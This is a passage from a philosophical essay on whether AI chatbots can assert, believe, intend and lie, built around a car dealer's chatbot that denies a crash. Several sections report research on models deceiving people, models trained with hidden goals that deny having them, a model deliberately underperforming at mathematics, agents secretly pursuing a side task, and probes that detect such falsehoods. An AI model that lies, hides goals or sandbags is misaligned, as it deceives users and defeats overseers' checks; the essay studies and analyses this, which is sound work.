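Tiehen agrees that if language models regularly appeared to lie in pursuit of their goals, that would be far better evidence of theory of mind than any test. He mentions an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) that, taken at face value, shows models trying to deceive people. So this part of his case could fail if models start to lie regularly, or if closer research finds that they already appear to.

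The definition of assertion is a bigger problem. Tiehen concedes that if asserting means expressing a belief, a model might be able to assert without having the concept of belief. Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults in conversation often rely on cruder shortcuts instead of working out each other's mental states. If Strawson's definition excludes much of what adults say to each other, a machine's failure to meet it doesn't show that the machine can't assert anything.

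### Does asserting require respect?

Almotahari, in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues from what people in a conversation owe each other. Following Grice, he treats conversation as a cooperative activity. Cooperative speakers have what he calls *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. If you want to know when the last train leaves, a cooperative speaker tries to tell you something true, relevant and informative.

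When two people are working together and one has discursive respect for the other, the other ought to return it, or he benefits from her efforts without doing his share. So I owe you an explanation or an apology if I walk off while you are in the middle of a sentence, but I owe a chatbot nothing if I close the browser tab in the middle of its reply. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for me, because otherwise I would owe it some in return, and that it therefore can't be a cooperative speaker. He thinks assertion is a way of passing on knowledge that requires the ability to cooperate, so he concludes that chatbots can't assert.

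Almotahari is surely right about the browser tab, but perhaps I owe the chatbot nothing because I can't hurt it, not because it ignores my goals. He himself suggests that chatbots aren't owed respect because they can't suffer the harm that a snub can do to a person. Something could take my goals into account very well and still be impossible to snub. He would deny that this was really respect, since respect between partners creates obligations. But then the browser tab example has less to do with how the chatbot treats me than with whether it can be harmed.

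The argument may also have little to do with lying. Almotahari says that conversations with very young children aren't cooperative in Grice's sense, so these children don't make assertions in his technical sense, though he accepts that they do in the everyday sense. If a very young child who denies peeking at a toy is lying, then lying doesn't require assertion in the technical sense, and a chatbot might also lie without it.

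### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think both sides are partly right. Unlike ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, current chatbots do much of what asserters do. Their replies often serve to inform. They can defend a claim, explain it, and withdraw it when somebody shows that it is wrong. They also seem to switch between asserting and other acts, such as asking, warning and pretending. People complain when a chatbot invents a court case in answer to a legal question, but not when it invents one for a detective story.

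Williams and Bayne accept that chatbots probably don't fully meet the usual requirements for understanding, belief, theory of mind and answerability, but they compare chatbots with toddlers. When a father asks his daughter what she did today and she says "Zoo!", she may have only a rough idea of what a zoo is and hardly any idea of what her father knows. Williams and Bayne think there needn't be a precise moment when she begins to assert things, just as there needn't be one when an infant taking a few unsteady steps becomes a walker. They call her a *proto-asserter*, meaning someone or something that has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them only partially. They think current chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mixture of features.

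Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022) doubt that speech acts come in degrees. A bet, for instance, is either made or not. Williams and Bayne can reply that the abilities needed for betting develop gradually, even if bets themselves don't come in degrees. But this doesn't help someone who has just bought a car and wants to know whether she can hold anyone to the statement that it has had no accidents, and it is hard to see what half a commitment would entitle her to.

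Another worry is that the self-cleaning thermometer might be a proto-asserter, since it meets some of the conditions for sanctions. Williams and Bayne reply that it lacks almost everything else. It can't defend its readings or switch from reporting the temperature to making one up for a story. They add that if it had these abilities, it would be less obvious that it wasn't one, which seems right.

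If chatbots are proto-asserters, they might be able to tell something like proto-lies. "Proto-lie" is a reasonable term for a two-year-old's denial that she peeked, but with a chatbot it matters which features of assertion are missing. A chatbot would need beliefs in order to contradict them, but it wouldn't need to be open to sanction.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes instead that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. They treat the chatbot as a character who can speak, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. "The chatbot lied" could then be true in the game without being literally true. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, chatbots differ from calculators only in being better props. The view also fits the car buyer badly, because she isn't playing at buying a car and isn't aware of pretending that the chatbot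 is a speaker.

### Who asserts if the machine does not?

When a machine announces that a train is late, somebody has usually told the passengers so, even if the machine hasn't. Philip Nickel (2013) compares artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She says the words, but the request is her father's. Philosophers call this speaking by proxy. Nickel thinks responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or "with nobody at all".

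Green and Michel think that machines perform speech acts on behalf of the people and organisations behind them. They imagine a police department whose AI system issues fines for traffic offences. The department takes responsibility for the system's fines, so any driver it fines has been fined by the police.

Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two ways of speaking for somebody else. A messenger who reads out a statement asserts nothing herself. A press secretary, who chooses her own words, makes assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can blame her if she gets it wrong. Williams and Bayne argue that ordinary chatbots fit neither description. A chatbot isn't a messenger, because nobody wrote the particular reply for it to deliver. If it is like a press secretary, it needs the same abilities as any other asserter, and treating it as a proxy was supposed to avoid that requirement.

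Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that people can't help holding some chatbots to account. He imagines an assistant called Alexa 2.0, which Amazon sells with a warning that it will make mistakes while it learns about its owner. If you order chocolate through Alexa and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But suppose you are in Amsterdam and Alexa tells you that a film starts at 8 pm, which turns out to be the time in Hong Kong. Löhr thinks it would be pointless to complain to Amazon, because the device isn't defective and no engineer controls what it says. So you complain to Alexa, which promises to be more careful.

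Löhr argues that we can't make sense of this exchange without treating Alexa as having said something and as answerable to *you* for it. If nobody is answerable, he calls this a speech act responsibility gap. We must then either extend our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or conclude that they don't speak at all, which leaves us with no words for what they do. He prefers to extend responsibility.

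He describes the exchange well, but people often talk to things as if they were answerable. Someone who mutters "You said ten past four!" at a stopped clock doesn't think the clock owes her anything. A company, however, can be answerable for statements it didn't foresee. If a waiter assures a customer that a sauce contains no nuts, the restaurant can't excuse itself by saying that the manager never approved the statement. A company that lets a chatbot answer its customers could be in the same position. It may benefit from telling customers to hold the chatbot responsible, since the chatbot has no money to compensate them.

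### Who lies about the car?

Programs A and B are both messengers, so a dealer who uses either to hide crashes lies to the buyer through it. If he thinks B's reports are accurate, the only possible liar is the programmer who wrote the rule to fool buyers. She may not be one, because the buyer takes the dealer's word, not hers. She may be more like someone who forges a service history that the dealer repeats in good faith.

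The dealer let program C answer buyers on his behalf, so on Green and Michel's view he has asserted that the car has had no accidents. He knows about the crash, because he gave C the record. That makes the denial an insincere assertion, and a lie if every insincere assertion is a lie. But he was at lunch and didn't know that C had denied anything. It seems better to say that he is responsible for a false statement but did not lie. If he reads the conversation that evening and leaves C running, hoping it will deny the crash again, he lies to the next buyer who hears the denial.

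A manager who tells a human salesman "Sell it, and don't tell me how" may avoid lying, but the salesman lies when he denies the crash. If the dealer gives C the same instruction and C can't assert anything, the buyer can end up with the same false belief without anyone having lied to her.

### Do people think that robots lie?

In *Can a Robot Lie*, Kneer (2021) surveyed ordinary people instead of philosophers. He recruited 399 participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of the 333 who met his criteria, such as passing an attention check.

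Each participant read one of four versions of a story about Ken, who works at the reception desk of a London hotel. Ken is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks that she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says that she isn't in the hotel. Mary is either in her office or has gone out without Ken knowing, in which case what he says is true by accident.

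| | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |

The percentages for intention are calculated from Kneer's regression results. When the statement was false, people judged the human and the robot almost identically. When it was true by accident, they were clearly more willing to say that the human had intended to deceive than that the robot had, but the difference in how many said each had lied was small enough to be due to chance. Kneer also asked how much blame Ken deserved, on a scale from 1 to 7. People blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both more when the statement was false.

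Kneer called for replications with other stories and methods. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a later study in which 498 people each read about a robot that lied, hid one of its own abilities or internal states, or seemed to have one that it lacked. People judged hiding an ability or state the most deceptive and approved of it least. The study didn't compare robots with humans, so it doesn't test Kneer's main result. Both studies also concerned robots in stories, and people's judgments might differ for a chatbot they had used themselves.

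Kneer's results suggest that the ordinary meaning of "lie" doesn't restrict lying to humans. A philosopher who says that robots can't lie simply because they aren't people departs from common usage. Usage may also affect who gets the blame. Kneer reports that in other experiments he ran with Michael Stuart, people who blamed a robot were less harsh on the humans who used it. Someone who runs a dishonest chatbot therefore has a reason to encourage people to call it a liar.

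But participants learned from the story what Ken thought. Almost everyone would also say the wolf lied to Little Red Riding Hood when he pretended to be her grandmother, and nobody concludes that wolves can lie. Most people are willing to call it lying if a robot really thinks Mary is in her office and tells a guest she isn't, to get the guest to leave. To apply this to Program C, we would need to know whether C thinks the car has crashed.

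## Do language models have beliefs that a lie could contradict?

Program C may have no beliefs about the car for its denial to contradict. In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that chatbots don't lie, because their developers build them to produce text that sounds right, whether or not it is true. They took the word "bullshit" from Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care about the truth. They call such speech *hard* bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead people about what he is doing, and *soft* bullshit if he doesn't. In their view, ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and it would be hard bullshit if ChatGPT intended to mislead people in this way.

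Herzfeld (2023), in *Is Your Computer Lying?*, also thinks that AI systems produce "merely bullshit". She argues that without emotions, a body or theory of mind, they have nothing internal to judge a statement's truth against. When a computer deceives us, she says, we should look for the hidden agent who benefits. With Program C, that agent would be the dealer.

One reply is that not caring about the truth is different from having no view about it. The advertiser who knows that a cream doesn't remove wrinkles, but would have said it does regardless of the truth, is both lying and bullshitting. So even if C is indifferent to the truth, it might have a view about the car and say something that contradicts that view.

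Butlin and Viebahn pointed out that developers may also train a chatbot to be correct. Human raters, though, can only reward what they *take* to be correct. A more general reply is that even a system built only to sound right may need to keep track of the truth.

### What use is truth to a text predictor?

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything", because all it does is predict sequences of words. He allowed that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is would be a figure of speech.

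Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this argument does not separate a system's goal from its way of reaching that goal. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, a network whose only goal is to predict text may do better if something inside it distinguishes true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the same point about people. Natural selection favours reproduction rather than truth, yet people believe many true things.

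Suppose a network has to predict what follows "17 + 28 =". A network that could add would do better than one that had only memorised the sums in its training text, which would fail on new ones. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on a kind of clock arithmetic. At first it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on others. Much later in training, it learned a general method that places the numbers on a circle, and then lost the memorised answers.

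Truth doesn't always help a model predict text, though. A model continuing a conspiracy theorist's blog post will predict it better by repeating the theory. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some circumstances favour inaccurate beliefs, or none at all, so they conclude only that experiments will largely have to decide whether language models have beliefs. Even on this limited conclusion, it doesn't follow that a model has no beliefs just because it was built to sound right.

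### Three accounts of belief

Such experiments require some idea of what a belief is. On a *representational* account, a belief is an inner state that represents the world as being a certain way and that the believer uses in reasoning. When the dealer parks the damaged car in a dark corner and discourages a buyer from looking underneath, the same inner state about the crash contributes to both decisions. To find such a state in a machine, researchers have to look inside it for a state that varies with whether the car has crashed, and show that altering this state changes what the machine does.

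On a *dispositional* account, believing something is being disposed to behave as if it were true. Someone who believes the ice on a pond is thin walks around it and calls her dog back, and what goes on in her head doesn't matter. Liars complicate this account. A car dealer who lies about a crash talks to buyers as if it never happened, but his belief shows in other things he does, such as refusing to let his daughter drive the car. Evidence about a machine's beliefs would therefore have to come from many situations, including some where it has no reason to mislead anyone.

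Dennett's account starts from how people predict behaviour. Someone playing a chess computer could predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but she usually assumes that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, and works out what it should do. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. On his view, any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs.

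We can predict Program B by assuming it believes the car has crashed and wants to hide this, but we can do just as well by reading its one rule. Program C has no such rule, so the intentional stance may be the only practical way to predict it. We would have evidence for this if someone who credits C with a belief in the crash predicted its behavior better than someone who doesn't. For instance, she might expect C to change the subject when a buyer asks about the frame.

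### Representations and goals

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. In the network that learned Othello from lists of moves, researchers could read off whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Other researchers found that internal activity in Llama-2, a model trained on text alone, encodes where places are and when events happened. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that states like these meet the conditions set by several theories of representation, including those based on information and on function.

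They are much less sure that language models have beliefs, because nearly every theory connects beliefs with action. Their best examples of models that act are coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. A coding agent may break a task into steps, test its work and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes the fault is in a particular file and wants the tests to pass.

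Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution. One is that a user sets the agent's goals, but this doesn't seem very important, since an employee's goals at work also come from somebody else. Another is that each session usually begins without any memory of the last. That doesn't seem very important for lying either, because a lie can contradict a short-lived belief, as when someone who forgets everything overnight lies during the day. They also point out that an agent's behaviour depends on its training, its developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them.

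Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Suppose C tells one buyer about the crash but denies it to another who worded the question differently. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs. Alternatively, the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. The inconsistency would then be evidence that it lies, not that it lacks beliefs. But lying could be used to explain any inconsistency, so this suggestion needs evidence beyond what the model says.

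### How a probe works

Researchers have looked for that support inside the network. As a model processes a sentence, it turns each word into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that tries to work out from the activations alone whether the sentence is true. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

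*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here the *a*'s are activations, the *w*'s are weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose there are two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 1, and *b* is zero. Then *z* = 3 − 1 = 2 and *p* is about 0.88, so the probe would classify the statement as "probably true". If *z* were zero, *p* would be exactly one half.

To find the probe's weights, researchers feed the model thousands of sentences that they have labelled true or false. They usually record the activations at the end of each sentence, because the model processes text from left to right and only those activations can reflect the whole sentence. They adjust the weights until the probabilities are close to 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones, then test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on.

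### The negation test

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small nonlinear neural networks as probes on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then tested them on subjects they had left out. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30b, and their probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts, but hardly any of the statements contained the word "not".

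A probe that can recognise truth should give "The earth orbits the sun" a high probability and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" a low one. To see how a probe might fail, suppose a network's activations recorded only whether a sentence contains a "not" and whether it describes a familiar fact once any "not" is removed.

| Sentence | Familiar (*a*₁) | Contains "not" (*a*₂) | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
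| The earth orbits the sun | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| The earth doesn't orbit the sun | 1 | 1 | No |
| The sun orbits the earth | 0 | 0 | No |
| The sun doesn't orbit the earth | 0 | 1 | Yes |

If the training sentences contain no negations, a probe can classify them all correctly using only familiarity. It will then label the second sentence true and the fourth false. Adding negations to the training data wouldn't help a linear probe here. To classify the two true sentences correctly, *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must be positive, so their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, must be positive. To classify the two false sentences correctly, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* and *b* must be negative, so the same sum must be negative. No weights can meet both conditions, so a linear probe can succeed only if the network has already combined the two facts into something closer to truth.

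Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did badly on the negated statements. Their accuracy on negated scientific facts fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained new probes, adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently learned something that usually accompanied truth in the training data.

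Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find truth without labels. They gave a network pairs made up of a statement *x*⁺ and its denial *x*⁻, and trained a probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving everything a probability of one half. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80 per cent, but when Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their denials, its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. Most of the probes had only learned to detect negation. A probe that gives every plain statement a probability of 1 and every denial a probability of 0 reduces the quantity to zero, its best possible value, without distinguishing truths from falsehoods.

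These are old results about an old model. They show that a probe's success on one set of sentences is weak evidence that it has found what the model believes. They don't show that LLaMA had no beliefs, because a probe can fail to detect beliefs that a model has.

### What would make a truth signal a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state represents a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

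- *Accuracy*: what researchers read from the state should mostly be true, at least on subjects where they would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: if the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the denial as false and treat paraphrases alike. It should also work for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
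- *Use*: the model should rely on the state, in the way a believer relies on a belief, when it determines what to write.

Accuracy isn't enough, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, and for those sentences "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and with "accepted by scientists". Coherence doesn't rule out these alternatives either, because the probability that a statement is both true and widely believed and the probability that it isn't both also add up to 1.

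Uniformity is the most debatable standard. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Max Tegmark and Samuel Marks (2023) found signs that a model represents truth differently in affirmative and negated statements about cities. If so, one probe might not work for both. But a mind could store its beliefs about cities and its beliefs about sums differently and still have both. Herrmann and Levinstein more or less agree, since they require uniformity partly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find.

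Under the standard of use, a system must use a representation for it to count as a belief, so even a perfectly readable truth signal might not be one. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle gives him stock tips that are always wrong. He reverses every tip and makes excellent forecasts. These forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but his uncle doesn't believe them and goes on buying the wrong shares. Likewise, a probe might extract the truth from a network that never uses the information the way the probe does.

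Researchers can test for use by altering the state and seeing whether the model's output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine someone who is going out in the rain and asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. Marks and Tegmark used a similar method on real models, altering the supposed truth signal and checking whether the models still judged sentences correctly.

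### Detecting knowing falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. Their definition deliberately doesn't require an intention to deceive. A knowing falsehood can be true, as Ibbieta's statement about the cemetery was, so the definition is close to the traditional condition that a liar believes what he says is false.

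The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something. For their purposes, a model believes a statement if it meets any one of three criteria:

- The conversation so far contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a search result that says so.
- The model makes the statement when nothing gives it a reason not to, but says the opposite under some pressure or incentive.
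- The model did well in training that it could only have done well in by absorbing the statement.

They assembled 163,016 conversations, mainly using the first criterion to decide which contained a falsehood, and trained the probes on about 153,000 of them. In most of these, the model gives an honest or dishonest answer. The user then asks a question like "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies yes or no. "Yes" is true after an honest answer, and "no" is true after a dishonest one. This has the same structure as the table of sentences about the earth and the sun, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "no".

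Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example of what it should detect than to a randomly chosen one of what it shouldn't. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The best probe scored 98.7 per cent at detecting when software agents were secretly working on a second task. The best alternative, an AI system that read the agents' actions, scored 97.7 per cent.

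Another test is more informative about belief. The researchers used eight versions of one model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. When two versions deny having the same goal, one may be lying and the other telling the truth in identical words. The probes distinguished false denials from true ones with scores between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent for five of the eight versions, and 81 and 83 per cent for two others.

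The last version, trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, scored only 63 per cent. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it didn't believe it had this goal. When they included an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the score rose to 93 per cent. They may be right, and another way of reading activations provides some evidence for their view. But defenders of such probes have to be careful with this explanation, because they could use it to excuse any failure.

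They also asked each version whether it had responded truthfully, and calculated how much it leaned towards answering that it hadn't. The median score was 91.3 per cent, so the probe, at 90.8, did no better on this test. This is fairly good news for anyone looking for beliefs, since two quite different methods mostly agree.

The first criterion less clearly identifies beliefs. Program B has a record that the car crashed, but this alone doesn't show that B believes it. The researchers have capable language models in mind, but even a capable model can overlook something in a long document. If the probes worked only on conversations like those in the training data, they might just be detecting a contradiction between two pieces of text. But they also worked when models denied having hidden goals, and nothing in those conversations contradicted the denials, so this explanation is less likely.

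### Belief, knowledge and fact

A model could believe things without understanding what a belief is, since Davidson's argument to the contrary fails. But a model that couldn't distinguish what people believe from what is true would have trouble planning to deceive them.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues designed questions to test this distinction in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). Their final study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks, "Do I believe that?" The right answer is yes, even if the claim is false. GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2 per cent of true claims and 64.4 per cent of false ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent on true claims to 14.4 per cent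 on false ones.

According to the averages in Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025), models released since GPT-4o came out in May 2024 were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. They judged about 91 per cent of true and false claims correctly, and also had little difficulty with other people's beliefs. When they were asked what "Mary" believes, their accuracy dropped by only 1.6 per cent if her belief was false, compared with 15.5 per cent for older models.

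If the newer models had no concept of belief, they should have had as much trouble with Mary's beliefs as with the user's. According to the press release, the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. That habit is understandable in a chatbot, since people who state a mistaken belief often benefit from being corrected. The question is also odd, because somebody who says "I believe that the Sun orbits the Earth. Do I believe that?" could easily be asking whether he *should* believe it.

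*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) reports a retest from August 2026. The researchers gave this task to ten models, using 500 true claims and 500 false ones, and varied the verb. In some versions the user "supposes" something, "was told" it or "read" it online. Depending on the verb, average accuracy on true claims ranged from 50 percentage points higher than on false claims to 14 points lower. The gap shrank or reversed with phrases such as "I don't think that".

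The reversal makes sense if models respond to whether the user is right. Somebody who says "I don't think that the Earth orbits the Sun" is wrong because the Earth does orbit the Sun, so a model would now correct the user when the claim is true. But the reversal could also occur if a model mistook a question about the user's belief for a question about astronomy. The retest therefore doesn't establish that the models understand the question and choose to correct the user. It does show that testing with one verb isn't enough to determine whether a model has the concept of belief.

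Other tests suggest that models' grasp of belief is uneven. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) found that models made almost no mistakes on stories like Maxi's, but notes that small changes could cause errors, such as making the containers transparent so that the person looking for the object could see where it was. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models, reports that earlier research found the same fragility. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), the 41-model study found that larger models were more sensitive to what characters know, though whether any model has theory of mind remains contested.

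So the failures with users' beliefs look more like a habit of responding to the facts than a complete lack of the concept. A model that answers correctly about Mary and wrongly about the user has at least part of the concept, much as Butterfill's Tom does. Such a model could still disbelieve its own statement, since on the lighter reading of the traditional definition that requires only a belief about the car.

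### Does Program C think the car has crashed?

The dealer gave C a record of the crash, so C meets the first criterion that Hollinsworth and colleagues use. But C may have overlooked the record, or written the denial because advertisements usually contain one, so the second criterion is a better test. Suppose C gets the same record but no instruction to sell the car, and an insurer asks about accidents. If C reliably describes the crash to the insurer and denies it to buyers, it probably hasn't overlooked the record.

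That would also be evidence of belief on the dispositional account, especially if C recommended checking the frame and quoted a lower value for the car. Someone taking Dennett's intentional stance could predict all this by assuming that C believes the car has crashed and wants to sell it when talking to buyers.

On the representational account, researchers would also need to find a state inside C that represents the car as damaged, and show that C uses it. The denial may not reveal this, because if they altered that state to represent the car as undamaged, C would presumably still write "This car has had no accidents", this time sincerely. They would have to look at something else, such as whether C stopped discouraging buyers from having the car inspected.

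Relying on what C tells the insurer raises another difficulty. In one of their eight tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only when its instructions said the user was a business customer. With business customers, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's false denials and 2 per cent of honest answers. When the instructions said the user was on the free service, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal.

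C the salesman and C the insurer's assistant might differ in the same way. If they do, C's honest report to the insurer doesn't show that the salesman believes the car has crashed. A lie to the buyer has to contradict what C believes while it is talking to the buyer, so researchers would have to look for the belief during that conversation.

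## Can a machine intend to deceive?

Suppose researchers find that while Program C is telling a buyer that the car has had no accidents, a state inside it represents the crash, and C uses that state to choose its words. Its denial would then contradict what it believes. But on the traditional definition, C has neither lied nor deceived anyone unless it was trying to make the buyer believe something false. Whether a machine can try to do that depends partly on the machine and partly on what an intention is.

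### What is an intention?

Suppose the dealer decides on Monday to hide the crash from a buyer who is coming on Saturday. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that forming an intention means committing to a plan. The dealer stops asking whether to hide the crash and starts working out how. He also rules out anything that would get in the way, such as letting his honest brother show the car. Merely wanting to hide the crash wouldn't commit him to anything, since he might also want to be honest.

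Some accounts of intention require more. Thormann's draft paper *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* mentions Reto Gubelmann's argument that language models have no intentions because they don't set their own goals. Others might say that an intention has to be a conscious aim. Both requirements seem to exclude some ordinary liars. A salesman who hides crashes because his boss told him to didn't choose the goal, and a practised liar can deny a crash without consciously thinking about it. Defenders can reply that the salesman could have refused and that the liar would know what he was doing if he stopped to think. It is hard to say what would count as C refusing or stopping to think.

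Functional accounts define an intention by the difference it makes to what someone does. Suppose a man phones his wife with some news, knowing that the call will wake the dog but not intending it to. He would still have phoned if the dog had already been awake, but not if his wife had already heard the news. We can test for this kind of intention without deciding whether anything is conscious.

### A war game

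Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, use this idea to define deception for machines that learn. They start from Carson's view that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They define belief and intention in terms of behaviour, which lets them avoid arguing about whether AI systems have a theory of mind.

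A structural causal game is a diagram of which variables affect which others, with probabilities attached. Some of the variables are the players' decisions and others are their payoffs. In one such game, a signaller *S* has an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. *S* knows which it is, but the target *T* doesn't. *S* either defends or retreats, and *T* sees this before deciding whether to attack. *T* gets 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. *S* gets 2 if *T* doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one.

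Suppose *S* always defends, and *T* attacks only if *S* retreats. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. With a weak army, *S* gets 2 by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating because *T* would attack. *T* learns nothing from seeing *S* defend, so it gets 0.9 on average by leaving *S* alone and only 0.1 by attacking.

Ward and colleagues' definitions, in slightly plainer words, are as follows. The letter φ stands for any proposition, here "*S* is strong".

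- An agent *believes* φ if it acts as though it knows that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it known that φ was false.
- An agent *intends* to influence something if that was its reason for acting. If the effect had already come about, it would have done something else.
- *S* *deceives* *T* about φ if *S* intends to bring about *T*'s decision, *T* believes φ and φ is false, and *S* does not believe φ.

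When its army is weak, *S* deceives *T*. *T* leaves *S* alone, as it would if it knew that *S* was strong, but it would have attacked if it had known that *S* was weak. *T* therefore falsely believes that *S* is strong. *S* defends in order to prevent an attack. If *T* were going to stay away anyway, a weak *S* would have retreated and received a payoff of 3 instead of 2. *S* doesn't believe that it is strong.

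The definition excludes a tennis umpire who misjudges a ball, because he believes his own call. It also excludes a submarine that sends another the true location of a minefield in a message that noise then garbles. The sender intended the other submarine to steer the right way, so it didn't intend the decision that resulted.

Under the definition of belief, *S* never believes that its army is strong, even when it is strong and *S* can see that it is, because *S* defends either way and so its behaviour doesn't depend on φ. For the same reason, *S* never believes that its army is weak. Yet *S* seems to know which army it has. The definition of deception still works here, because it requires only that *S* lack the belief, much as Carson's does. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends, and this is likely to be a particular problem with deceivers,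 who try to hide both.

### Would the program still deny the crash?

We can apply this definition to the dealer's programs by asking whether each would still deny the crash if the buyer already believed there hadn't been one, or if the denial couldn't affect the sale.

Program B would print the same denial for a buyer who is already convinced that the car is perfect, and for one who has paid and only wants something for her files. Its rule connects the word "crash" in a record with a sentence, and has nothing to do with buyers or sales. So B doesn't intend to influence anybody. The programmer does, if she wrote the rule to win over buyers and wouldn't have bothered had they not cared about crashes. B was the clearest case of deception on the functional account, which doesn't require intention, but on Ward and colleagues' definition the deceiver is at most the programmer.

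Somebody would have to experiment with Program C to find out. Suppose C has the same record and the same instruction to sell the car, and talks to three buyers, who all ask about accidents. Anna knows nothing about the car. Bruno has said he wants it for spare parts, whatever has happened to it. Chloe has already paid and can't get her money back. If C denies the crash to Anna but describes it to Bruno and Chloe, its denial seems to depend on what the denial can achieve. If C denies the crash to all three, the denial looks more like a habit.

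This test can miss real intentions. A human salesman who meant to deceive Anna might also lie to Chloe, in case the two women met or Chloe sued. People also go on telling a lie that everyone already believes, because changing the story would be more trouble. Likewise, if we take away the war game's extra point for doing what suits the army, a weak *S* gains nothing by retreating even when no attack is coming. It might then defend either way, though it would still be bluffing when an attack was possible. So the test works best if C has some reason to tell Chloe the truth. She might say that she is about to drive across the Alps and needs to know what to have checked.

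### The dog at the door

Ward and colleagues' definition of deception may also be too broad. It requires *S* to intend *T*'s decision, but not to intend anything about what *T* believes. If Mei says "blue" only because she wants the adult to lift the blue cup, she meets this condition without thinking about his beliefs.

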